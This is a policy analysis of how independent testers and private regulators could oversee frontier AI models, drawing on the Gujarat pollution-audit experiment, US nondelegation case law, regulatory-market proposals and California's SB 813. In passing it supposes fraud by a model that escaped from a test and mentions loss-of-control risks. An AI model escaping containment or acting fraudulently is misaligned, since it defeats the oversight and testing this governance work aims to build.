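Since 1996 Gujarat had required certain highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a certified private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator. The rules looked strict. The regulator could decertify a dishonest auditor and cut off the water and electricity of a plant that submitted no audit. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, a version of the rotation that the former SEC chairmen wanted.

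In practice, nobody trusted the audits, and the regulator barely read the reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old system. The new rules made four changes:

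1. **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
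4. **Accuracy bonus.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system so the researchers could check how accurate ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors put 73 per cent of the plants just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention, while the colleges found only 19 per cent there.

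Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still placed 39 per cent of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the researchers found no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping their readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal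 limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many were still above the limit afterwards. These plants faced the greatest risk of penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator closed, disconnected or threatened to close plants in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

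The researchers introduced the changes as a package, and the sample was too small to test the parts separately, so the experiment can show that the package worked but not how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. This evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison, because the bonus started at the same time for every plant under the new rules. The design rules out the explanation that the new rules simply attracted better auditors, because some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the new one.

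Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, even with some back-checks. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, and warn that the results might fade over time if auditors began colluding with the back-checkers.

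### Rules for an AI tester

These cases suggest that AI developers should not choose their own testers, although most now do. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that a committee assign evaluators by competence, and that developers be able to object only to a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications. Random assignment would be harder for AI testing than it was in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) named six private organisations that test AI models, and their skills differ. A tester also needs time to learn how a developer works, so assignments of several years may make more sense than drawing a new tester for every model. Duflo and colleagues make the same suggestion for financial auditors.

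Developers can still pay, as long as they can't withhold the money or attach conditions to it. The PCAOB's compulsory levy is a good model. The fee also has to cover the real cost of the work, which Gujarat's low audit fees did not. But a central fund doesn't remove testers' own financial conflicts, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would examine. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Strict rules like these could leave an AI testing body with very few people to hire.

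Someone independent of both the tester and the developer should repeat a random sample of the tests. The comparison with Gujarat is weakest here, because two laboratories that measure the same chimney should get roughly the same number, whereas an AI model's score also depends on the set-up each team chooses. A bonus for matching the second team might therefore discourage testers from looking for anything unusual. Until the methods improve, it would be safer to check whether the tester really ran the tests it reported, whether another team can reproduce them on the same version of the model, and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The PCAOB's inspections of audit firms resemble these checks more than the back-checks in Gujarat do.

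The 737 MAX case is mainly a warning about disclosure. Boeing had no duty to share the simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. An AI developer should have to hand over alarming test results and report later changes to its model. A testing body will need developers' help, but a developer's employees should not decide on the government's behalf that its model has passed. Employees who disagree with their managers need to be able to go directly to the supervising agency.

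*Audit Cards* (2025) offers a checklist of what testers should disclose about their own work, including how the evaluators were selected, how much time they spent, what access they had, what the developer kept from them and what ties they have to the developer. Most of this could be public even when the dangerous details of a test have to stay secret.

Better reports may change little if nobody acts on them. Gujarat's dirtiest plants reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity and often did. CAISI has no comparable power over an AI developer, so even honestly reported test results might not lead a developer to change its model.

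## 1936 to 2026: what authority American courts let private regulators hold

The Gujarat regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity was a government agency. If Congress gave a private AI testing body comparable power, developers could challenge it under the private nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule against giving private parties unsupervised governmental power. A private body may help the government only if it stays subordinate to a federal agency, so judges consider whether the agency can review and change what the body does. They disagree about how early that review must happen, which matters for a body that would fine developers or hold back their models.

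### The coal cases

The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to two Supreme Court decisions about coal. A federal law had bound smaller producers to the wages and hours that the largest producers negotiated with mine workers. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court held that the law violated the smaller producers' right to due process. It called the arrangement "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the people making the rules had interests opposed to those of the competitors who had to follow them.

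Congress amended the law so that regional boards of producers would propose minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or modify them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

If a group of large AI developers could write rules that automatically bound a start-up, that would repeat the arrangement in *Carter Coal*. If the group had to send its draft standards to an agency that could rewrite them, it would look much more like the boards in *Sunshine Anthracite*.

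### When a private body is really part of the government

Congress can't settle a body's constitutional status by calling it private. In 1995 the Supreme Court treated the passenger railway Amtrak as part of the government for free-speech purposes. Congress had created Amtrak by statute to pursue governmental objectives, and the government had kept a permanent right to appoint most of its directors.

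In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), both sides accepted that the PCAOB, the audit regulator whose members the SEC appoints, was part of the government. They disagreed about the President's control over it. The SEC could remove PCAOB members only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the President could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause as well. The Court struck down this double protection but let the PCAOB continue to operate, with members whom the SEC could dismiss at will.

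A 2008 law let Amtrak help write performance standards that affected freight railways. A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, struck the arrangement down in 2013 as a delegation to a private company. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that Amtrak was not private, noting that the political branches controlled its board, defined its mission and in practice supervised its budget. The D.C. Circuit struck the arrangement down again in 2016 because Amtrak, although governmental, had its own commercial interests and was regulating its competitors.

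Government control over the board and budget of a private AI testing body helps to show that the body is subordinate. But if Congress also creates the body by statute and the government appoints most of its directors, courts may treat it as governmental. Its leaders may then have to be appointed as federal officers, by the President with the Senate's consent or, for less senior posts, by the President alone, a court or the head of a department. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) makes this objection to FINRA, which enforces federal law without officers appointed this way.

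### Expulsion, fines and advice

A Harvard Law Review comment, *Alpine Securities Corp. v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), described the private nondelegation doctrine as "dead to both academia and the courts" until a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, used it against FINRA. FINRA had tried to expel Alpine through a fast procedure. The D.C. Circuit temporarily stopped it in July 2023, and on 22 November 2024 a panel ruled 2–1 that expelling Alpine before the SEC could review the case was probably unconstitutional. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025) calls this the first successful blow to FINRA's enforcement power. The ruling was preliminary, and Alpine's other constitutional claims went back to the lower court. According to Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*, other challenges to FINRA continue in several federal courts,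 and some contest its authority over people who never registered with it.

Fines raise a separate problem that also affects government agencies. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its own in-house judges, because the accused had a right to a jury. *Quasi-Governmental Prosecution After Jarkesy* (Ryan, 2026) extends the objection to FINRA, the PCAOB and the private regulator of horse racing. The Court has since taken up similar challenges to penalties from other agencies, including one against the Federal Communications Commission (Direct Selling News, 2026) and one against the Labor Department, listed for the November sitting (Law360, *Up Next At High Court*).

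The Court's fullest recent discussion of private bodies is in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for people who would otherwise go without it. A private non-profit corporation projects the fund's costs and the companies' revenues, and the FCC uses those projections to set what each company owes. The Court upheld the arrangement because the FCC appoints the corporation's board, approves its budget and can revise its projections.

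The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the projections. The Court found it enough that the projections "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". This helps an AI testing body whose supervisor knows less than it does, since the supervisor's approval would count in law even if the supervisor rarely objected. But the corporation in this case made no policy and mostly did arithmetic, while deciding how much help with a biological weapon is too much involves far more judgment.

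### The split over horse racing

A dispute over horseracing rules has now put the hardest questions for an AI regulator before the courts. In 2020 Congress gave the private Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority power to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety, under Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversight. Congress copied much of the scheme from securities law but left out the supervisor's power to change the private body's rules. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's choice.

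The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, struck down the Authority's rulemaking power in 2022. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to cancel, add to or modify any of the Authority's rules. In June 2026, the court confirmed in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Judge Duncan) that this change had fixed the problem with the rulemaking power, but it struck down the Authority's enforcement powers.

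The Authority and its contractor could investigate, issue subpoenas, search premises and impose fines without asking the FTC. The FTC could review a sanction afterwards, but the sanction applied in the meantime unless the FTC or an administrative judge paused it. The Authority could also sue for an injunction, and the FTC had no role in those suits before or after they were filed. In one case, private investigators searched a veterinarian's trailer and found two forgotten buckets of a newly banned substance. The Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. Duncan compared the scheme to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, where the enthusiasts would still be enforcing the law even if the mayor could review the fines.

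The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, had unanimously reached the opposite conclusion on 17 December 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) reports. The court considered later review of sanctions sufficient, at least when challengers attack the whole law instead of a particular penalty. It added that the FTC could write rules to restrain the Authority's investigations or require the Authority to ask permission before any enforcement action. Duncan answered that Congress had given these powers to the Authority and that an agency cannot rewrite a statute.

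The federal government sides with the Sixth Circuit. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the rule on how often a jockey may strike a horse. The Authority watches a video of the race and decides whether the jockey broke the rule. The FTC can watch the same video and decide again, so the Authority's decision is in effect only a recommendation. The example is convincing for horse racing, but an AI agency could repeat a disputed test only if it had the model, the computers and the staff to run it. Without them, its review would mostly mean reading the private body's report.

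Parties in both cases have asked the Supreme Court to review them, and the government wants it to take the Fifth Circuit's case. The Congressional Research Service listed the petitions as pending in September 2026. The Eighth Circuit once agreed with the Sixth, but the Supreme Court told it to reconsider after *Consumers' Research*, and the Eighth Circuit had not ruled again by June.

The Fifth Circuit also made a finding that would help an AI testing body: the Authority was private, so its directors did not have to be federal officers. Its founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress acted, and the government appoints none of its directors. That reasoning weakens the Washington Legal Foundation's objection to FINRA. However, the Supreme Court Report lists a petition in which a racing company asks the Supreme Court to reject the Fifth Circuit's reasoning.

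The court also rejected the argument that self-interested people were regulating their competitors, because the Act's conflict-of-interest rules keep people with a financial interest in the regulated horses off the board. An AI testing body with developers' executives on its board would have a weaker defence. Independent experts who own shares in the developers could also be a problem.

FINRA has a stronger claim than the horse-racing body to being subordinate to a government agency. Duncan notes that the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, withdraw FINRA's enforcement role and remove its board members for cause, and that only the SEC can bring civil suits. The FTC has none of these controls over the horse-racing body. The court expressly declined to say whether FINRA is constitutional. If Congress wanted a private AI regulator, it would still be safer copying the securities law in full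 than copying the horse-racing law.

### The President's control over the supervisor

In June 2026 the Supreme Court also changed the position of the agencies that would supervise private regulators. It held by six votes to three that the President may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the ruling. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history.

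The *Slaughter* ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Court's reasoning applies to commissions that issue binding rules, judge cases or sue companies. Removal protection now looks weak for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which Thomas suggested as a model for supervising AI. The Court left open whether the President can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers whom an agency head appoints.

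A private testing body that answers to an agency to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine could therefore end up answering to the President through that agency. A President who wanted a favoured company's model released could threaten to dismiss the agency's leaders if they upheld the finding that it had failed a test. Developers might also fear that the agency would delay the models of a company that had criticised the administration. Using CAISI as the supervising agency would not avoid this problem, because it is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the President can already dismiss.

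Congress can still reduce this political pressure. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum of commissioners, or a supermajority vote that would need support from the minority party. For AI, Congress could require a supermajority only for decisions that overturn the private body's test results. That would make it harder to interfere politically, but also harder to correct a bad test.

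### Six powers an AI body might hold

No court has ruled on a private AI regulator, so applying these cases to one involves some guesswork. The last column of the table rates how likely courts are to insist on the review in the middle column. A body subject to that much review would be fairly likely to survive a nondelegation challenge.

| Power | Agency review | Confidence that courts would require it |
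|---|---|---|
| Advise, or test models that developers volunteer | None, if an agency makes every decision with legal effect | High that no further review is necessary |
| Write binding standards | Approval before a standard takes effect, with power to rewrite it | High; the Fifth and Sixth Circuits agree |
| Demand access to models or records | Approval of each compulsory demand | Low; the Sixth Circuit accepts less |
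| Fine a developer | Full review before the fine takes effect, and possibly a jury trial | Low; the circuits disagree and the law on juries is changing |
| Expel a developer from a compulsory body | Full review before expulsion takes effect | Moderate; *Alpine* was a preliminary ruling |
| Block a release | A decision by the agency itself, or its prompt confirmation, followed by access to a court | Moderate to high, by analogy with *Alpine* |

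Congress should be careful about copying into an AI law the provision that automatically approves a FINRA rule when the SEC misses its deadline. After *Consumers' Research*, a developer could argue that an agency's silence doesn't count as approval. The argument might fail, since the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules at any time, but Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring a signed agency decision on any standard that can stop a release. Technical updates that don't change the pass mark could still take effect quickly.

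The disagreement between the circuits would do the most harm when a private body demands access to a model. Testers can do little without the model, and a developer who expects a bad result has good reason to refuse. A developer based in Texas could sue there and rely on the Fifth Circuit's decision, while a court in Ohio might uphold a body with identical powers. The cautious solution is for the private body to request access and for the agency to order it if the developer refuses. This would add delay only in disputed cases.

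Whether a developer facing a fine gets a jury may depend on the reason for the fine. In *Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court required a jury because securities fraud resembles the fraud that juries have heard for centuries. A penalty for deceiving testers would be much like one for securities fraud. A penalty for failing to submit a model on time is more like a workplace-safety fine, which the Court allowed an agency to impose without a jury in 1977. The Court read that decision narrowly in *Jarkesy* but did not overrule it. An AI body could avoid much of this difficulty by referring serious cases to the agency, which would then sue in federal court.

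A voluntary association could expel a developer without raising a constitutional problem. If the law required developers to be members before releasing an AI system, expulsion would be at least as serious as it was for Alpine.

A private body has to act to impose a fine, but if the law forbids release until a model passes, it can keep the model off the market by doing nothing. The agency may then have no decision to review. A statute would have to let the developer go to the agency after a fixed period and settle whether the model stays off the market during an appeal. Keeping it off protects the public if the tester was right, but if the developer wins, the model may be out of date by then.

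### Frazier's case for several smaller bodies

The fullest constitutional treatment of the idea is by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who also wrote the Cato Institute essay that ties more coercive powers to closer public control. The usual case for delegation rests on expertise and speed. Frazier's abstract for *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), adds that the science of testing needs investment on a scale that public institutions handle badly, and that other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than one run by Washington alone.

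Frazier calls this argument serious but incomplete, because industry self-regulation has repeatedly failed and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may overlook. He points out in the Cato essay that the supervision that would satisfy the courts also brings back the delays a private body was meant to avoid.

Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, concludes that Congress should divide the evaluation of AI models among private bodies. One might evaluate cyber risks under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and another might evaluate biological risks under the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum level of testing for all the bodies. Congress would set deadlines for agency review and send appeals over exclusion to a designated federal court. Minor problems would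 lead to a provisional certificate and time to fix them.

Smaller bodies would make it easier to see who holds which power, but they would not change the constitutional test. A cyber body that could block a release on its own would raise the same constitutional problem as a general one. The plan also relies on agencies that already understand their subjects, but the cybersecurity agency still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after its release. No existing department is the obvious one to handle loss of control. A general-purpose model could need passes from several bodies, and it could not be released until the slowest had finished.

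The strongest objection to Frazier's plan comes from the arguments for delegation in his abstract. If expertise is so scarce that government needs to borrow it, dividing the few experts among several bodies may leave each of them weak. Frazier expects competition between evaluators to improve their methods, but he admits that developers might look for the most lenient one. The example of the rating agencies gives some reason to take that risk seriously. His case for separating powers is more persuasive than his case for dividing subjects among several bodies. Congress could separate powers with a single private body, which would set standards and run tests while an agency issued orders, imposed penalties and made release decisions.

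### The free-speech objection

A developer could accept all this supervision and still object that the government should not require AI systems to pass tests before release. The Advocates' *Freedom First* argues that AI systems generate speech and can make editorial decisions, so government approval of their output in advance raises serious First Amendment questions. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. *Freedom First* accepts that the Amendment does not rule out all regulation of AI.

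The objection is strongest for open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Other researchers study and modify these weights, which are often released with code and a scientific paper. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that requiring a licence to publish encryption code was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, so it is not precedent, but a developer can still use its reasoning.

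The usual reply to the free-speech objection is that a release test, like a car's crash test, concerns what a product can do. Software is a harder case because it can be both speech and a working tool, but courts have allowed regulation of what it does. In 2001 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, agreed that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the law was aimed at what the program did. A test of whether a model can break into a power company's network has a similar aim, but courts would probably strike down a test that failed models for the political views in their output.

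This reply is easier to defend for a model that customers reach through a company's servers, since the company is selling a service and can change or withdraw it. Open weights strengthen both sides' arguments, because they look more like a publication and nobody can recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous. It is uncertain how courts would weigh those two facts.

Careful procedure would help in either case. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film licensing system must provide quick decisions and prompt access to a court, and must put the burden of proof on the censor. An AI law with a short fixed testing period and a clear list of dangerous capabilities would be more likely to survive a challenge than one that let officials hold a model until they felt satisfied. Congress could also exempt the accompanying papers and ordinary research code, which would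 narrow the dispute to the working model.

### What needs an act of Congress

A President can start a testing scheme by executive order, without new legislation. The order can direct CAISI to test models that developers offer, sign agreements with those developers and take advice from a private body. It can also direct agencies to prefer tested models when buying AI, within the limits of procurement law. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* recommends starting this way and calls the moment when Congress makes participation compulsory "the constitutional hinge".

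An executive order cannot by itself oblige a private company to submit a model for testing. The President needs authority from the Constitution or a statute, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 after President Truman seized the country's steel mills without either. Existing statutes may provide some authority. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, to make developers report safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Requiring developers to report results is a much smaller demand than requiring their models to pass, and a court would closely examine any claim that an old statute contains a general licensing power.

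An agency also cannot simply hand its own powers to a private body. Duncan quotes a 1996 decision in which the D.C. Circuit accepted that when Congress has specifically given an agency responsibility for a statute, the agency may not shift that responsibility to a private actor. The agency can use the private body's tests as evidence, but it has to make the decision itself.

Only Congress could make membership or testing compulsory, charge developers a levy, create new penalties, forbid the release of untested models or exempt the body from competition law. Congress should also write the agency's control over access orders, fines and blocked releases into the statute, because under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning the agency could not add that control later by rule.

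## 2019 to 2025: proposals to license private regulators of AI

FINRA is the only body of its kind, so a broker that dislikes its rules cannot switch to another. Other proposals would have the government license several private regulators and let AI developers choose among them. Supporters expect competition to produce better tests at lower cost, but developers might choose whichever regulator had the least demanding rules.

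### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out the idea of licensing private regulators of AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which they released in December 2019. They updated it in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) and revised that version for a law journal in 2026. Clark is now at Anthropic, one of the companies such a scheme would regulate.

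In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. Each AI company must buy regulation from one of them but can switch to another. The regulator sets technical requirements, monitors its clients and can fine them. The government audits the results, and it can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short. (In the United States, those private fines could now meet the same constitutional objection as the horse-racing body's.)

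The main argument for the scheme is that it would attract investment in AI safety. Hadfield and Clark cite an estimate that only 2 per cent of AI research concerns safety. If the law guaranteed customers for regulation, investors would have a reason to fund testing tools, and safety researchers would have a reason to leave AI companies and set up testing firms. Elected governments would still make the value judgements, which industry standards bodies now make without answering to voters.

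Hadfield and Clark explain how licensed private regulators might address the risk of biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which would attack the developer's models to find their weaknesses. An expert group would license companies whose work justified high confidence that a model would not help non-state groups make dangerous toxins, even under the strongest known attacks. The experts would define "high confidence" and tighten their requirements as they learned more.

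The closest working example in the 2019 proposal is the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales. Under a 2007 law, a government-appointed board approves the bodies that regulate lawyers and can seek to cancel a body's approval if it seems likely to fail to meet the law's objectives. Nine bodies had approval when Clark and Hadfield wrote the proposal.

Medical devices offer a partial international example. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit of a manufacturer by a private auditor, and officials watch some of the audits to check the auditors. By August 2018 there were 14 auditors, and the number of participating manufacturers had grown from 222 to 2,711 in about a year and a half. The growth shows that manufacturers prefer one audit to five, but not that the devices became safer. Governments write the scheme's standards, so the auditors compete only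 to check compliance.

### Paying regulators to stay vigilant

A private regulator that invests in good tests has higher costs than one that doesn't, and the government may be unable to tell them apart. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory to work out what kind of payment would make the investment worthwhile.

In the model, each regulator chooses to be high-quality or low-quality, and AI companies see that choice before deciding whether to develop their systems safely. Companies race in pairs for a large prize. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it down.

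In the paper's main example, an unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, with a 60 per cent risk of disaster. If nobody is checking, two safe companies earn 49 each in the model's units and two unsafe ones earn 30 each, leaving out a small short-term benefit. But a safe company racing an unsafe one loses the prize and still pays for its safety work, so it earns −1. A high-quality regulator, which catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time and cuts it to half the speed of a safe one, raises the safe company's earnings in that race to about 39. Companies therefore tend to be safe under a high-quality regulator and unsafe under a low-quality one.

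The government can give every regulator a flat payment, or pay a bounty only to regulators that catch an unsafe company. It can also use what the paper calls a vigilant incentive, in which it pays every regulator but takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe conduct.

Suppose the payment is 1.2. Before any payment, a high-quality regulator loses 1 and a low-quality one breaks even and catches nobody. If companies behave safely only under a high-quality regulator, the regulators end up with:

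| Payment | High-quality regulator | Low-quality regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a good regulator deters the conduct it would be paid for catching. Only the vigilant incentive makes quality pay, and only if the payment is large enough:

$$g > \frac{r_l - r_h}{1 - p_l^2}$$

Here $g$ is the payment, $r_l$ and $r_h$ are the profits of low- and high-quality regulators before the payment, and $p_l$ is the chance that a low-quality regulator catches an unsafe company. Squaring $p_l$ assumes that a regulator must catch both companies in the race to keep the payment. In the example, the payment must exceed 1, so 1.2 is enough. If the low-quality regulator caught half of all unsafe companies, the threshold would rise to 1.33 and 1.2 would be too little, because that regulator would keep the payment by luck too often.

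Even a sufficient payment doesn't keep every regulator vigilant. If companies become safe regardless of who regulates them, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one 0.2, so regulators have a reason to cut back on quality, and unsafe conduct can return. If companies are unsafe regardless, a high-quality regulator catches both companies only 36 per cent of the time and loses about 0.57 on average. The government could raise the payment until high quality was profitable even then, but Bova and colleagues warn that regulators would then also slow down companies whose risks were worth taking. In their comparison, direct government regulation with equally good tests reduced risk more than the market did, but it also slowed more of the harmless work.

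The vigilant incentive also depends on the government discovering what the regulator missed. The government would need some expertise and access to do this, and it delegated because both were scarce. It might only need to repeat a sample of the tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat, which would cost much less than testing every model.

### Legal protection in exchange for certification

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, borrowed the idea of competing private regulators from Hadfield and Clark but made joining optional for developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that a government commission license private bodies to publish safety standards and audit developers once a year. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (private lawsuits over harm) when someone else caused the harm by misusing their model. For example, the victims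 of a cyberattack could not sue a certified developer whose model the attackers had used.

A developer would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover claims under consumer protection or civil rights statutes, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud by a model that escaped from a test. Ball also offers weaker versions. The protection could stop at $500 million of property damage, or courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

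Ball argues that lawsuits are a poor way to govern a technology with so many uses. Judges and juries without expertise would write the first AI safety standards, based on whichever cases reached them, and only about half the money paid out in tort cases goes to victims. He also points out that fraud victims can't sue the telephone company. This comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI developers, because a telephone company carries a conversation between other people, whereas a model can itself supply the dangerous instructions and its developer can train it to refuse.

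A developer that took reasonable care already has a defence against a negligence claim, so the full protection would matter most to a certified developer that had been careless, but not grossly careless. A better reason for offering it is that it would also spare careful developers the expense of proving their care in court.

### California's SB 813

In February 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced a bill proposing a version of this exchange. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) points out that Fathom also hoped to become one of the private certifiers.

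The March 2025 version called these certifiers multistakeholder regulatory organisations (MROs). An applicant would send the state's attorney general a plan for auditing developers, dealing with risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and deciding when an updated model needed a new certificate. The attorney general would judge the plan and the applicant's staff and independence from the AI industry, but could not change the plan. Designation as an MRO would last three years. The attorney general could revoke it earlier if the plan was misleading, the MRO systematically failed to follow the plan or lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or a model it had certified caused significant harm.

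The bill would have protected developers more than Ball's framework. Certification would have been a defence to any claim for injury or property damage caused by the model, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that immunity gives companies less reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. It also noted that the bill set no threshold for an MRO's independence and had each MRO audit its own independence. Business groups and consumer lawyers, who usually take opposite sides in such arguments, both opposed the bill.

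By May 2025 McNerney's bill offered certified developers only a presumption that they had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes this change and new rules requiring MROs to disclose their donors and certification income. The bill then stalled over its potential cost. According to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*, the Senate voted 31 to 7 in January 2026 to pass a rewritten version, which replaced the attorney general with a state commission and the MROs with independent verification organisations (IVOs). A California Assembly analysis describes a later version under which the commission would have written both minimum and advanced safety standards.

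Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker law on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates no commission. By January 2028, an existing state agency must set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the developer it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

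A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered ones from auditing compliance with state law. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, complained that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards had settled.

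### Shopping for a lenient regulator

In all these schemes the developer chooses who will judge it and usually pays the fee, as issuers did with credit-rating agencies. The game-theory model does not test this directly, because it assigns each company a regulator. But Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators they think will be lenient. In the model, that would widen the profit gap between low-quality and high-quality regulators. If leniency brought in an extra 1 in fees, the government's payment would have to exceed 2 instead of 1.

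Ball's answer is to penalize developers for their regulator's failures. If the commission revokes a private body's licence for negligence, every developer that body certified loses legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful developer would therefore avoid a regulator known to be lax. This might work if the commission were willing to revoke licences. But with only two or three private bodies, revoking one licence could immediately expose much of the American AI industry to lawsuits, so the commission would be under great pressure not to do it. Clark and Hadfield describe the same problem with the rating agencies, whose ratings were used in so many financial rules that the threat to withdraw their approved status wasn't credible.

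Timing also weakens the threat of revoking an MRO's designation. Under the early versions of SB 813, the developer's legal defense depended on whether the model had a certificate when the victim was hurt, so revoking the designation afterwards would not have helped that victim.

Hadfield and Clark reply that licensed regulators would compete on cost and convenience rather than strictness, because each would have to achieve the outcomes set by the government. That is plausible for self-driving cars, since officials can count accidents and compare one regulator's clients with another's. But they can't judge a regulator of biological risk by counting attacks, because attacks are rare and the evidence from them might come too late to be useful. The expert group would have to examine the tests instead, and its judgement of what counts as "high confidence" would in effect be a safety standard written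 by a public body.

Governments also need staff to audit regulators. Clark and Hadfield cite a 2015 government report on aviation in which one federal inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing certification work for the FAA and reviewed the work of only nine in fiscal year 2014. They hope governments will find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than a thousand companies. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen developers, so watching five or ten regulators instead would save the government little effort.

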